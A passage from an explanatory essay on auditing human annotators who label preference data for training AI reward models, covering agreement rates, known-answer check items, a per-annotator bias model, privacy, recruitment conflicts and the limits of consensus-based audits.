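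Fixed limits cause the same problem in labelling. If the better of two responses leads by 2 on the Bradley–Terry scale, an average annotator should choose it 88% of the time. If it leads by only 0.5, the figure is 62%. Suppose one annotator labels 100 pairs with the larger gap, another labels 100 pairs with the smaller gap, and each chooses the better response 75 times. The first annotator is four standard errors below the expected score, and the second is more than two and a half above it. A contractor who dismisses everyone below 80% would lose both, including the unusually good one.

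The expected rate changes as the policy improves, because its responses become closer in quality and so harder to tell apart. Agreement can then fall even if annotators work as carefully as before. Developers therefore have to recalibrate, as gymnastics does, but every few weeks instead of every four years.

Two kinds of check item can be used to audit annotators. Repeated pairs test whether annotators agree with themselves, which catches carelessness and changing standards. Known-answer pairs test whether they are right, because a proof, a software test or a planted error settles which response is better. An annotator who is correct on 90 of 100 known-answer pairs has an estimated accuracy of 90%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The check items should look like ordinary work, because annotators who recognise a test may be careful only then, much as ski jumping judges seem to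 behave better when an Olympic appointment is at stake.

A statistical model can combine this evidence. A simple version for pairs is

log-odds that annotator j chooses A = k × (r(A) − r(B)) + b × (x(A) − x(B))

Here r is the reward that all annotators share and x is a feature such as length. For annotator j, k measures how reliably their choices follow quality, and b measures how strongly they favour the feature. With a quality gap of 2 and no bias, an annotator with a k of 1 chooses the better response 88% of the time, and one with a k of 0.2 does so 60% of the time. Five annotators of the second kind must all make the same choice to provide as much evidence as one of the first. Fitting the model gives the less reliable annotators' labels the appropriate weight without discarding them.

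The model needs a lot of data on each person. With 100 choices between otherwise equal responses, the standard error of b is about 0.2, which is just small enough to detect a bias of 0.45. That is four or five times as many items as it takes to detect a similar bias in skating, because a choice between two responses contains less information than a mark that can be compared with a whole panel's. A developer who collects ten labels from each of thousands of people can estimate biases only for groups.

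The 2026 Rasch model and Kleine Buening and colleagues' median method, both described earlier, also treat annotators individually. Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping annotators can reverse majority verdicts, so a developer that excludes annotators should report results with and without them.

### Privacy and recruitment

The data used in an audit can be sensitive. If x records whether an essay leans left or right, then b is an estimate of the annotator's politics, which the annotator may not have agreed to disclose. Replacing names with codes gives limited protection when the pool is small. In a pool of 200 experts from ten fields and ten countries, each combination of field and country contains two people on average, so publishing each expert's field and country would let colleagues identify many of them.

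If the developer published nothing, only the developer could look for bias, as was the case for the skating organisation when marks were anonymous. A reasonable compromise is to publish labels with a random code for each annotator but no personal details, and to let outside researchers submit analyses for the developer to run on the full data. The developer would return only averages over large groups. Annotators should know before they start which records the developer keeps and for how long.

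Most developers also depend on someone else to find their experts. A contractor paid for each label the developer accepts has a reason to send people who agree with existing labels, much as a skating federation had a reason to send loyal judges. A product team that recruits raters for its own model has a more direct conflict of interest. The ski jumping results suggest that people who don't benefit from high scores should choose the raters, and that raters should get future work based on their accuracy on items with known answers, not on their agreement with existing labels or the product team's satisfaction.

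Conflict-of-interest rules are easy to copy. An expert shouldn't rate research plans from their own laboratory, and an employee of one AI company shouldn't compare its model with a rival's. Excluding people for their school of thought is riskier. Zitzewitz notes that a compatriot judge's higher marks might correct a bias against the skater rather than create one in the skater's favour. If a developer bars economists of one school from rating that school's essays, only the school's critics will be left to rate them.

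### Why consensus can't expose a shared bias

If all annotators share a bias, their average contains it too, as with the nine judges who all added 0.3 for fame. An audit that compares annotators with that average can't detect the bias and counts anyone who doesn't share it as wrong.

The statistical model above has the same weakness. Its predicted choices all stay the same if d × k is added to each annotator's preference for long answers, using that annotator's own k, and d × x is subtracted from the reward of every response. No number of labels can therefore show whether the pool values length correctly or overvalues it. The model can only be used to estimate which annotators like length more than the others do.

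Suppose the fluent answers discussed earlier, with an error that only 30% of annotators notice, appear in 20 of 100 audit pairs. The developer uses the majority choice of nine annotators as the correct answer. On the other 80 pairs, the majority is right, and an ordinary annotator is right 95% of the time.

| Agreement with the majority | 80 ordinary pairs | 20 pairs with the hidden error | Total |
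|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary annotator | 76 | 13 | 89 |
| Annotator who is always right | 80 | 2 | 82 |

The perfect annotator scores worse on agreement, so a developer who kept only people with at least 85% agreement would dismiss the one person who catches every error. Known-answer pairs, for which someone has established the correct answer by other means, would reverse the ranking, giving the perfect annotator 100 and the ordinary one 82.

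Nobody can establish the correct answer for essays and advice, but the developer can still run experiments to test for particular biases that annotators share. If annotators prefer a padded version of a response to the original, even unanimously, when the padding adds no information, they share a bias towards length. Such experiments find only the biases that somebody thought to look for.
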